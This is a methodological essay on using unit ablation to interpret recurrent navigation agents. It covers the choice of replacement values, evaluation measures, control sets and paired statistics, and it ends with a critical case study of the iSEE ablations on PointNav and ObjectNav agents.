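The variable `ablation_steps` can contain every step or only one. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) kept blocks of units at zero for entire episodes in small agents that balance poles and swing up pendulums. This tests whether the agent can manage without those units, while ablating them for one step tests whether their values matter at that moment, for example just before the agent stops. After a one-step ablation, the clearest measure is the change in the action probabilities at that step or soon after, because one odd step may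 hardly affect the SPL of a long episode.

A single change to a unit lasts longer when the unit's gate $z_t$ is small. If $z_t$ stays at 0.1 and no other unit is affected, 12% of the change remains after 20 steps. If $z_t$ stays at 0.5, 0.1% remains after ten steps. The change can last longer if it spreads to other units through $U_z$, $U_r$ and $U_n$.

Agents can also recover from much larger disturbances. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) reports a test in which simulated walking robots received all-zero hidden states for the first 100 steps of each episode. They moved poorly during those steps and then returned to their usual reward per step. An agent's recovery after a brief ablation therefore doesn't show that it can perform well without the units.

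### Damage from abnormal activity

Any replacement can push the network into a state that never occurred in training. The off-distribution objection to ablation is that if the agent then fails, the cause may be the abnormal state rather than the missing information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the network needed, and "spoofing" is harm from the false information that the replacement inserts. Suppose an agent is 6 metres from its target, and its distance unit is set to a value from an episode in which the target was half a metre away. If the agent stops at once, the wrong distance caused the failure, and the agent might have managed well with no distance at all. The early stop shows that the policy uses the unit, but it exaggerates how much the policy depends on the information.

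Spoofing is harder to interpret if the replacement conflicts with the other units' values, as when together they give the impossible direction (1, 1). Training never shaped the network's response to such a state, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the policy normally works. In a recurrent agent, the state also feeds into the next step, and the disruption can build up over hundreds of steps.

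An unnatural state is not always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if it has no effect downstream, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. To test whether an altered state's distance from natural ones can distinguish the two, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted inactive pathways in four language models and looked for interventions that worked through them. On a pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state did worse than guessing in every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

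Liu and Chen got better results with a check further downstream, in which they forced later units back into the range they have on ordinary inputs and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. They intervened to produce a particular answer rather than to remove information, but the check could be adapted to navigation. If an ablated agent does much better once its later activity is forced back into the normal range, abnormal activity probably caused much of the damage.

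### Fitting the least harmful value

Li and Janson's own remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the units with the constant values that do the least harm. For a navigation policy, one could fit these values by comparing the action probabilities with and without the replacement over many recorded steps:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\ \big\|\ \pi(\cdot \mid h_t \text{ with } h_{S,t} = a)\big)\Big]$$

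The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The vector $a$ has one value for each unit in the targeted set $S$. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start with $a$ at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce the loss.

Li and Janson also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Suppose a unit can take the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and holding it at each gives an average loss of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. Resampling the three values equally often gives a loss of 0.4, the average of the three. An average is never below its smallest member, so the constant 0.5 does at least as well as any random mixture of the values. Because this constant also carries no information about the situation, Li and Janson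 attribute the extra loss of 0.3 from resampling to spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which it had to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the standard methods could be avoided without giving the model any more information.

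For a navigation agent, the guarantee holds only for the recorded steps and the chosen loss, and an ablated agent may reach situations that the recordings don't cover. The values that best preserve the action probabilities may not best preserve SPL. If the replacement enters the carried state, the formula above leaves out its effect on later steps, so the fitting also has to run the recurrent layer forward.

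### How much the choice changes the result

Recent comparisons suggest that the replacement value often changes the size of an ablation's effect more than the ranking of components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a stable ranking in GPT-2 small under zero, mean and resample ablation, and with random noise matched to each component's average and spread. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same group of components ranked first under zero and mean ablation. But rankings do not always agree. Li and Janson compared rankings with one from a reference method that takes replacement values from a matching sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

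The choice of replacement values matters much more when a test replaces most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the test removed the components needed for a prediction. When the test kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A sufficiency test that kept ten of a navigation agent's units and replaced the other 502 would also depend heavily on the replacement values.

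A milder replacement can also hide differences between components. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of components in a pilot experiment. It treated a large effect only as evidence that the components were necessary under complete removal.

All of these comparisons used transformers, which do not carry a hidden state from step to step as a GRU does. In a navigation agent, small differences between replacements could grow over an episode, so running at least two is worthwhile. If zeroing the units ruins navigation but setting them to their mean does not, the policy probably depends on their constant contribution, not the information they carry. If resampling harms navigation but a fitted constant does not, the agent can navigate without the units' true values, although false values can disrupt it.

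## Running the damaged agent: measures and controls

An experimenter can measure the damage from an ablation in two ways. In a full run, the damaged agent steers itself for a whole episode. In a recorded-state test, the experimenter takes states from the intact agent's episodes, ablates the chosen units, and calculates how much the action probabilities change. The results can differ greatly, because only a full run includes the consequences of each wrong move.

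### Full runs and recorded states

The change at one recorded step is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Averaged over $N$ steps, it is

$$D_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid h_t) - \pi(a \mid \tilde h_t)\big|$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the hidden state with the chosen units replaced. If the intact agent would move forward with probability 0.7 and turn left with probability 0.1, and the ablation changes both to 0.4, then 0.3 of the probability has moved.

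Suppose that at every step, an ablation moves 1% of the probability to stopping, so $D_S$ is 0.01. Over 100 steps, the chance of stopping too early is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and an agent that has stopped can't correct its mistake. Another ablation might move 10% of the probability from turning left to turning right. Its $D_S$ is ten times larger, but if the agent turns the wrong way, the next camera image shows the doorway on the wrong side, and the agent can turn back.

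Errors can also compound, because a small error can take a robot into situations unlike its training data, where it is likely to make more errors (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026). In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a full robot-arm policy with one that worked without readings of its own arm's state. They removed an input, not hidden units, but the comparison is the same. On recorded demonstrations, the policy without these readings had 0.93 to 1.03 times the error of the full policy. In full runs on one set of tasks, it succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the full policy.

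To find out why, they saved exact snapshots of the simulator just before the arm grasped an object, and let each policy continue from there:

| Policy that continues | From successful runs of the full policy | From failed runs of the policy without arm readings |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Policy without arm readings | 38.9% | 5.6% |

The full policy could complete nearly all the failed runs, so most were still recoverable. The policy with the missing input did better from good positions than from those it had reached itself, but it still failed more than half the time. Its earlier errors therefore explain some of its failures, but the missing input also kept causing new errors. Each figure comes from only 36 attempts, but the differences are large.

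An experimenter could run the same test on an ablated navigation agent by pausing a failing episode, restoring the units, and seeing whether the agent recovers. A recurrent agent also needs a hidden state to continue from. Replaying the damaged agent's observations through the intact network produces the hidden state that the intact network would have had after the same route.

Together, the two evaluations suggest different explanations:

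| Recorded states | Full runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | Little damage | The policy depends little on these units in the episodes tested |
| Large change | Little damage | The agent corrects its errors, or the new actions are just as good |
| Small change | Severe damage | Small errors compound, or the units matter at rare moments or in places the intact agent never visits |
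| Large change | Severe damage | The units strongly affect ordinary choices, and the agent can't compensate |

If the experimenter restores a recurrent agent's intact memory before each step, the change measured on recorded states can also be small because the test misses any damage that would build up in the memory. Replaying a whole recorded episode through the damaged network lets that damage build up while keeping the route the same.

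Recorded-state tests are fast and can predict full runs fairly well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between an overall score on recorded data and a score from full simulated drives. Some systems still ranked differently on the two scores, partly because very cautious driving scored well on recordings but led to timeouts in full drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that tests on recordings often penalize valid alternatives. An ablated agent that passes a table on the left instead of the right may be navigating just as well, so a large $D_S$ shows that the units affect the agent's choices, but not that it needs them to navigate well.

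### What to measure in a full run

Success rate and SPL are the usual starting point. SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average path efficiency of the successful episodes. If SPL is 0.23 and the success rate is 0.46, the average efficiency is 0.50. If an ablation reduces them to 0.17 and 0.424, the efficiency falls to 0.40, so the agent fails more often and takes longer routes when it succeeds. SPL can also differ between agents with similar success rates. Wijmans and colleagues found that their blind agents reached the target about as often as agents with a depth camera, but by less efficient routes.

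A one-metre detour reduces SPL to 0.67 on a two-metre path, but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre path. Batra and colleagues therefore warn against comparing SPL between sets of episodes with shortest paths of very different lengths. Running every version of the agent on the same episodes avoids this problem.

Episode length is harder to interpret. It falls if the agent stops too soon and rises if it wanders, and these changes can cancel out in the average. Oracle success helps distinguish early stopping from wandering. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines an episode as an oracle success if the agent comes close enough to the goal at any point, whether or not it stops there.

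| What the damaged agent does | Success rate | Oracle success | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before reaching the target | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reaches the target but doesn't stop | Falls | Little change | Rises |
| Searches without finding the target | Falls | Falls | Rises |

A wandering agent may pass the target by luck, so some of these episodes are worth replaying as well. Anderson and colleagues also suggest recording the final distance to the goal and the number of contacts with obstacles. Contacts should be counted per metre travelled, since a longer walk gives the agent more chances to hit something.

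An ablation can also change how an agent moves without making it fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one model, OpenVLA, they zeroed individual features whose activity changed at events such as grasping. When the arm succeeded both with and without the ablation, its path shifted by an average of 4.47 centimetres, compared with 1.84 centimetres when random features were ablated.

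### Removing more and more units

A removal curve plots performance against the number of units removed. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked units first, adds more in order of rank, and repeats this with units in random order. An invented example might give these success rates:

| Units removed | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 46% |
| 20 | 31% | 45% |
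| 50 | 12% | 42% |

Dividing the area between the two curves by the 50 units removed gives an average gap of 15.8 percentage points. This average doesn't depend on choosing a single set size, but the shape of the curves still matters. Two rankings can have the same average gap even if most of the damage occurs in the first ten removals for one and only after 40 for the other.

The effect of removing more units varies widely between tasks and layers. Meyes and colleagues removed from 5% to 90% of a layer in their pole and pendulum agents. The agents could generally still balance a pole after losing up to half the first layer, but even small ablations in the second layer caused a sudden drop in performance. In the tasks that involved swinging up a pole or pendulum, some ablations increased the return.

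The order of removal also affects the curve. The twentieth unit may look vital only because the experimenter has already removed the 19 units that could have replaced it. Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders for each of their image classifiers to average out such effects.

### Control sets

If navigation gets worse after the loss of 20 target-distance units, the loss of any 20 units might have done the same. Each control addresses a different version of this objection:

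| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Many random sets of the same size | Losing this many units is harmful whichever ones they are |
| Sets with similar variance and outgoing weights | The targeted units are influential in general |
| A set chosen for another concept | Any units that a probe ranks highly are equally important |
| Episodes or tasks that don't need the concept | The ablation damages navigation as a whole |

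One random set is not enough, because a few units may be vital for unrelated reasons. In one layer of the robot-arm model π0.5, Jin and colleagues zeroed three random features one at a time, and the success rate changed by −24.9, −0.4 and +1.1 percentage points. An experimenter who drew only the first would have greatly overestimated the typical damage.

With $R$ random sets, the experimenter can count how many do at least as much harm as the targeted set. If the count is $r$, the p-value is

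$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + R}$$

If four of 99 random sets are at least as harmful as the set chosen using the probe, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. With only nine random sets, $p$ can't fall below 0.1, even if none of them is as harmful.

Random units may differ from the targeted ones in ways unrelated to the concept. Fixing a nearly constant unit at its average changes almost nothing, so a random set full of such units will look harmless. For mean ablation, the typical size of the change that unit $i$ causes in the action scores is

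$$m_i = \sigma_i \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a W_{a,i}^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the unit's standard deviation and $W_{a,i}$ is its weight for action $a$. A unit with $\sigma_i = 0.5$ has ten times the effect of one with $\sigma_i = 0.05$ and the same weights. To build a matched set, the experimenter pairs each targeted unit with another whose $\sigma_i$ and action weights are similar. In a recurrent agent, the weights into the next hidden state should also be similar.

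Jin and colleagues' results show why random features are not enough as a control. In the part of π0.5 that produces movements, zeroing one event-related feature reduced success by 81 to 96 points, while zeroing random features lowered it by 1 to 23 points on average, depending on the layer. But zeroing features chosen only for their high average activity did just as much damage as zeroing event-related ones, so the large drop is little evidence that the link to events matters. OpenVLA provides better evidence, because zeroing event-related features there reduced success by 19.2 points and zeroing highly active ones reduced it by only 4.5.

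However, matching can hide a real dependence. The targeted units may have large outgoing weights because the policy relies on their information. If ablating equally influential units does as much harm, the targeted units may still be necessary, but the damage is not specific to their concept. It is best to report both random and matched controls.

A set of units chosen for another concept is a fair control because it has been through the same probe and ranking. Comparing the two sets tests whether each ablation causes the failures predicted for its own concept. Researchers should separately ablate any units that appear in both sets. Experiments on grid-like units use a related control, silencing other units from the same layer. Tests that remove directions need control directions, as in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026).

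The experimenter can also ablate the same units on different episodes. Removing units that encode which rooms the agent has searched should do little harm when the target is in view from the start. Jin and colleagues similarly suppressed features on the task used to select them and on a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features evidently mattered, but probably for movements that many tasks share. In navigation, the control episodes should be about as difficult as the others, because very easy episodes can hide moderate damage.

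### Counting failures by kind

In 2020, researchers tested a specific prediction about how an agent would fail at CoinRun, a video game in which it must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. In one layer of the agent's network, they found patterns of activity that tracked particular hazards. They then edited the next layer's weights so that one of these patterns no longer affected it, which was roughly equivalent to setting a single channel to zero. If the agent used the buzzsaw pattern to avoid buzzsaws, removing that pattern's effect should make it run into buzzsaws but still avoid enemies.

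They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted failures by what the agent had hit:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures at buzzsaws became 34 times as common after the first edit, and no other kind of failure increased. The second edit left buzzsaw failures unchanged. Each edit served as a control for the other, so general damage can't explain either result. The overall failure rate rose from 0.73% to 13.05% after the first edit, but that figure alone wouldn't show which kind of failure had increased.

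The second edit was less precise. The number of levels the agent failed at enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, far more than chance would explain. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed some while they were still moving left. The edit may also have damaged the agent's ability to detect enemies in general.

The edited agent could also still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness would cause, (12.76 − 0.37)/(32.20 − 0.37). The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Repeating the edit raised this share to around 50% at most before it affected other abilities.

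This network has no memory, so the experiment leaves out the difficulties of a recurrent agent. Counting failures by kind has another weakness, because one failure can prevent another. An agent that stops after three steps can't hit the sofa at the far end of the room, so a drop in collisions may only mean that the episodes became shorter.

### Comparing the same episodes

Suppose that an intact agent succeeds in 460 of 1,000 episodes and the damaged agent in 424. If the two runs used separate random samples of episodes, the difference in standard errors would be

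$$z = \frac{0.460 - 0.424}{\sqrt{\frac{0.460 \times 0.540}{1000} + \frac{0.424 \times 0.576}{1000}}} = \frac{0.036}{0.0222} \approx 1.6$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the experimenter can give both agents the same buildings, starting points and targets, and see what happens in each episode:

| | Damaged agent succeeds | Damaged agent fails |
|---|---|---|
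| Intact agent succeeds | 370 | 90 |
| Intact agent fails | 54 | 486 |

The 856 episodes with the same outcome don't favor either agent. If the ablation made no difference, the other 144 should split about evenly between losses and gains. McNemar's test compares the actual split with an even one:

$$z = \frac{90 - 54}{\sqrt{90 + 54}} = \frac{36}{12} = 3$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. Success still falls by 3.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change narrows from [−8.0, +0.8] to [−5.9, −1.3]. The paired test is more precise because it doesn't treat differences in difficulty between episodes as noise.

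An exact calculation is safer when there are few disagreements, and *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses one when there are fewer than 25. For example, if the damaged agent loses eight episodes and gains two, the exact p-value is 0.11, which is weak evidence.

Both agents should run on every episode, including those the intact agent fails. Here the ablation turns 90 of the intact agent's 460 successes into failures, a loss of almost 20%, but it also turns 54 failures into successes. If the experimenter kept only the 460 successful episodes, those gains would be missed, and failures due to chance would look like damage. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, which used only starting positions where the intact π0.5 had succeeded, suppressing a random feature for 30 steps reduced success on one task to 26.7%. Without a second run of the intact model, it is hard to tell how much of this drop was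 due to chance.

Repeated runs of one episode are not independent evidence, and neither are 1,000 episodes from only ten flats. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) notes that McNemar's test can give misleadingly small p-values in such cases. The paper uses a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole scenes at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the difference. A navigation experiment can resample whole buildings in the same way, and the method also works for SPL.

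Detecting a small effect takes many episodes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. *PhAIL* (2026) estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs, depending on how often the two policies disagree. Each control set needs its own runs, so testing 99 random sets on 1,000 episodes each would take 99,000 runs. That may be feasible for a small simulated agent, but it rarely is for a large model or a physical robot.

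The experimenter should also compare the targeted and control ablations directly. If the targeted set lowers success by 3.6 points and a control set lowers it by 2, only the targeted effect may be statistically significant, even though the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

### Several trained agents

Testing one agent over a thousand episodes can show that it needs certain units, but not that agents trained in the same way generally do. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which compares robot policies on 8,000 matched pairs of cases, notes that its intervals don't cover differences between training runs. Such differences can be large. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with the same design and data, those that generalized best withstood ablation better than those that generalized worst.

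The experimenter needs to train several agents from different random starting weights and repeat the procedure for each. Unit 10 in one agent doesn't correspond to unit 10 in another, so each agent needs its own probe, ranking and control sets.

Suppose the targeted ablation changes the success rate by −6, −5, −1, 0 and +2 percentage points in five agents. The average change is −2 points, with a standard error across agents of 1.5. It may be clear that the first agent depends on the ablated units, but the five results together are weak evidence that this kind of training usually produces this dependence. Running another 10,000 episodes with the first agent would not strengthen that evidence.

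## A full case: target, reachability and distance units in indoor agents

Dwivedi and colleagues combined probing, ranking and ablation in a system called iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts). They ablated units linked to the target, to obstacles and to distance travelled in PointNav and ObjectNav agents. Ablating units ranked for distance from the start had the largest effect, but this is poor evidence that the agent uses that distance.

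### The agents and the recordings

The agents move through furnished kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and bathrooms in the simulator AI2-THOR. For each task, Dwivedi and colleagues trained one agent with a ResNet image encoder, a deep network already trained on photographs, and one with a small convolutional network. Each encoder feeds a recurrent layer of 512 units. The agents' ObjectNav success rate of 45.8% was modest by later standards.

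The human-driven routes supplied 28,000 samples for training the probes and 20,000 for validation. The concepts covered the agent's own position and actions, the target's distance and visibility, and reachability, or whether the agent could stand at a given spot. Each spot, defined by its distance and angle from the agent, has its own reachability concept. For example, one label in the public code by Dwivedi and colleagues stands for the spot two grid steps straight ahead. A unit that responds to a chair in front of the agent may therefore carry no information about a wall on its left.

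Dwivedi and colleagues concluded from these probes that the agents encode reachable locations, the target's visibility and progress from the starting point. They then set each of the highest-ranked units to its mean activation and let the agents navigate.

| Agent | Units set to their mean | Share of the layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | 10 for target visibility | 2.0% | SPL falls more than in either test with 50 units |
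| ObjectNav | 50 at random | 9.8% | Less damage to SPL than the 10 visibility units |
| ObjectNav | 50 for reachability | 9.8% | Success rises |
| PointNav | 50 at random, or 50 for reachability | 9.8% | Little effect |
| PointNav | 50 for distance from the start | 9.8% | Success and SPL fall almost to zero |
| PointNav | 6 of those 50, also ranked for target distance | 1.2% | Drastic drop |

### Target visibility in ObjectNav

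The ObjectNav agent has no sensor that gives the target's position, so it has to recognise the object when it comes into view. Removing ten visibility units did more damage than removing 50 random ones, so the number of units removed can't explain the result. The 50 reachability units also ranked high for a probed concept, so a high rank alone was evidently not enough to make a unit important.

This is good evidence that the policy needs these ten units, but weaker evidence that it needs them for target visibility. When a target is in view, it is usually also fairly close, and the agent may be about to stop, so the units could instead encode distance or the upcoming stop. Replaying the failed episodes would help. An agent that can no longer register the target should still wander near it about as often as before, but then walk on. If it also gets stuck in corners far from any target, the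 units probably do something else as well.

The replacement value matters here too. Suppose a visibility unit is 1 when the target is in view and 0 otherwise, and the target is in view at 10% of steps. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0.1, which the policy would probably treat as "no target". This changes the unit by only 0.1 when the target is out of view, but by 0.9 when the target is in view and the agent should approach it or stop.

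### Why success might rise without reachability units

Removing the reachability units raised the ObjectNav agent's success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent explored more, which is plausible because an agent that turns away from every narrow gap may never see the far side of the room.

Mean ablation could produce this behaviour by itself. If a unit is 1 when the way ahead is free and −1 when it is blocked, and the way is free at 80% of steps, its mean is

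$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

Holding the unit at 0.6 may give the policy a constant signal that the way is probably free, which would make the agent push forward more often. Setting the unit to a typical "blocked" value instead would test this. If success then fell, the original gain came from the value inserted rather than simply from removing the information.

An agent can also lose some of its ability to avoid obstacles without much change in success or SPL. In AI2-THOR, a forward move into a table fails and leaves the agent where it was. The failed move uses a step but adds nothing to the path length, so SPL does not include it. An agent that bumped into the table five times before turning could get the same SPL as one that turned immediately. The count of failed moves is the measure most directly related to reachability.

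A later ObjectNav experiment shows how hard it is to diagnose exploration from the standard scores. *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI* (2023) compares an agent called EmbCLIP with a version that squeezes its 1,568 input numbers through a bottleneck of ten before they reach a 512-unit recurrent layer. On AI2-THOR rooms the two agents scored as follows:

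| | EmbCLIP | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| SPL | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Average episode length | 121 steps | 86 steps |
| Curvature of the path | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average path efficiency of 0.82 for EmbCLIP and 0.69 for the version with the bottleneck. The second agent travels farther relative to the shortest path, but its episodes are almost a third shorter and it wastes far fewer steps on turning. Its lower path efficiency is therefore not enough to show that it finds more targets because it wanders more. To support the exploration hypothesis for the ablated agent, one would want to know how much of the room it visited, along with its steps, turns and failed moves.

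The same experiment makes it less surprising that an agent can improve after losing information. Probes on the compressed input were worse at identifying which of 125 kinds of object were present. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 0.55 to 0.29. They were slightly better at detecting whether the target was visible within a metre, with accuracy rising from 0.87 to 0.92. So this agent did better with less information about other objects, but it had trained with the bottleneck from the start, whereas the ablated agent used a policy trained on all 512 units.

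### The distance-from-start result

For PointNav, removing 50 random units or 50 reachability units had little effect, while removing the 50 units ranked highest for distance from the start reduced success and SPL to nearly zero. The obvious interpretation is that the agent tracks this distance and needs it to navigate.

It would be odd for an agent in this task to rely on its distance from the starting point. A sensor reports where the target is at every step, so the agent has no clear need for that distance. Dwivedi and colleagues re-examined the 50 units and found that six also ranked highly for distance to the target. Removing only those six caused a drastic drop in performance.

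The overlap is less mysterious once one considers the geometry. Let $D$ be the distance from the start to the target, $r_g$ the agent's current distance to the target, and $r_s$ its distance from the start. The three points form a triangle, so

$$|D - r_g| \le r_s \le D + r_g$$

If the target is 8 metres from the start and the agent is 1 metre from the target, the agent must be between 7 and 9 metres from the start. A probe with access to $D$ and $r_g$ can therefore estimate $r_s$ closely when the agent is near the target, even if no unit stores $r_s$. When $r_g$ is 6 metres, the range widens to between 2 and 14 metres, though walls usually rule out much of it. This alone can make units that store the target's distance rank highly for distance from the start.

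Both explanations predict that removing all 50 units will be disastrous, so the first ablation can't distinguish between them. Splitting the set can:

| Units removed | If the policy uses both distances | If the policy uses only target distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Severe damage | Severe damage |
| The shared six | Severe damage | Severe damage |
| The other 44 | Some damage, unless other units hold the same information | Little damage |

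Removing the six units is enough to explain much of the collapse, but this doesn't prove that the agent ignores its distance from the start. The other 44 units matter most for that question. To be evidence that the agent uses this distance, removing them would have to do more damage than removing 44 comparable units ranked for something else.

The six units may also carry the target's direction, and replaying the failed episodes would help show whether losing the distance or the direction caused the failures. An agent without the distance should still head roughly the right way but stop at the wrong place or never stop, while one without the direction should go the wrong way from the first few steps.

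Even so, the result shows the limits of comparing with an untrained agent. Probes could also read target distance from untrained agents, yet in the trained network the units that ranked highly for it were among the most important.

### The constant unit at the top of the ranking

The top-ranked unit for distance from the start has a variance of $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$, a standard deviation of about 0.00007, in a layer whose values can range from −1 to 1.

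A decision tree can still use a unit that barely varies, because each split depends only on whether a value is above or below a threshold. Splitting at 0.50003 on this unit can separate the data as cleanly as splitting on a unit that swings from −1 to 1. But the policy's action layer multiplies each unit by a weight, so the size of the variation matters. For a typical fluctuation of 0.00007 to change an action's score by even 0.1, the weight would have to be about 1,400.

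If this unit differs very slightly between episodes with a distant target and episodes with a near one, the trees could combine it with the units for target distance. Suppose the agent has walked straight towards its target and is now 3 metres away from it. The agent is 5 metres from the start if the target was originally 8 metres away, but only 1 metre if the target was 4 metres away. A tiny difference in the unit that separates these two cases would help the probe a lot, and the unit would have a large Shapley value.

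So the policy could hardly be using the top-ranked unit for the concept, and the damage comes from lower-ranked units that also carry information about another concept. Checking each unit's variance before the ablation would have revealed the first problem, and comparing the unit rankings for different concepts would have revealed the second. Both checks need only the recordings and take a few minutes.

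### Units that no probed concept needed

Probes can only test for concepts the experimenter thought of, so Dwivedi and colleagues also removed 25% and 50% of the units that weren't needed to predict any of the probed concepts. Any loss of performance in this test must come from something other than the units the probes picked out. The policy might depend on a fact that nobody probed for, such as whether a wardrobe hides part of the room, or the removed units might help keep the memory stable.

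Alternatively, the leftover units may hold copies of the probed concepts that the trees did not select but the policy still uses. Training new probes on the leftover units alone would distinguish these explanations. If the new probes recover target visibility as well as the old ones did, the damage from removing the leftover units is only weak evidence of missing concepts. If they recover none of the probed concepts and removing the units still makes the agent worse, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

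The absence of damage would be ambiguous too, since the leftover units still in place may hold copies.

### Does removing 10% of the units have no effect?

Dwivedi and colleagues also state that removing 10% of the units has no effect. This is true for some sets of units but not for others. In PointNav, removing the top 50 units for distance from the start (just under 10% of the layer's 512) nearly eliminated successful navigation. Removing six units, or 1.2% of the layer, was enough to reduce it drastically.

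Random sets can easily miss a dependence this concentrated. The probability that 50 units drawn at random from 512 include none of the six is

$$\frac{462}{512}\times\frac{461}{511}\times\frac{460}{510}\times\frac{459}{509}\times\frac{458}{508}\times\frac{457}{507} \approx 0.54$$

More than half of all random sets would include none of the six. The chance that a random set contains all six is about one in 1.5 million. If the agent can cope with losing one or two of them, almost every random ablation will look harmless, however many the experimenter runs. The random result is a fair baseline for the typical unit, but it doesn't show that the agent would cope with losing every possible 10% of its memory.

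The claim also needs to specify a behaviour. An ablation that leaves PointNav success unchanged may still make the agent bump into more furniture. The paper's abstract describes the agents as encoding reachable locations "to avoid obstacles", but neither ablation of reachability units supports that purpose. Ablating them changed little in PointNav and raised success in ObjectNav. The agents may well use reachability to avoid obstacles, but the ablations don't settle this, because reachability could be spread over many units and success and SPL can miss collisions.

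Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that analysing single units is a limitation of their method. In the case of reachability, ablating the 50 units ranked highest for the spot straight ahead may leave intact the units for spots slightly to the left and right, from which the policy could work out most of what it needs. A concept could also exist only in a combination of units, such as the difference between two units that each vary for other reasons, in which case neither unit would look important alone.

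### Repetitions and later agents

These ablations appear to have no published replication as of late 2026. The code page from Dwivedi and colleagues offers the recorded activity, the probes and the unit ranking, but lists neither the ablation code nor the trained agents. Anyone can check the overlap between two rankings or the variance of a unit, but they would have to train new agents to repeat the navigation runs. Those agents would have their own vital units, perhaps many more than six, so repeating the ablations on them would be more informative than rerunning the originals.

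Later research has done more probing than ablation. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) applied linear probes to the memories of two ObjectNav agents along fixed routes. One agent had extra training based on scene graphs, which record the objects in a scene and their relations. Probes on that agent's memory were better at identifying which objects it had seen earlier and where there was free space, especially behind it. The camera doesn't show what is behind the agent, so that information has to come from memory. Free space behind the agent would therefore be a good concept to test by ablation, because the next image couldn't immediately replace what was lost.

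In the closest later PointNav experiment, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) periodically set a real robot's whole GRU memory to zero. Doing this every three seconds cut success from 100% to 75% in a small test, so the robot evidently benefited from its memory but could often manage with only the last few seconds of it. Ablating the six PointNav units for a whole episode can do more harm than these occasional resets if the units mostly relay the current sensor reading. Holding them at their means blocks that reading at every step, whereas the sensor can restore it almost immediately after a reset of all 512 units.

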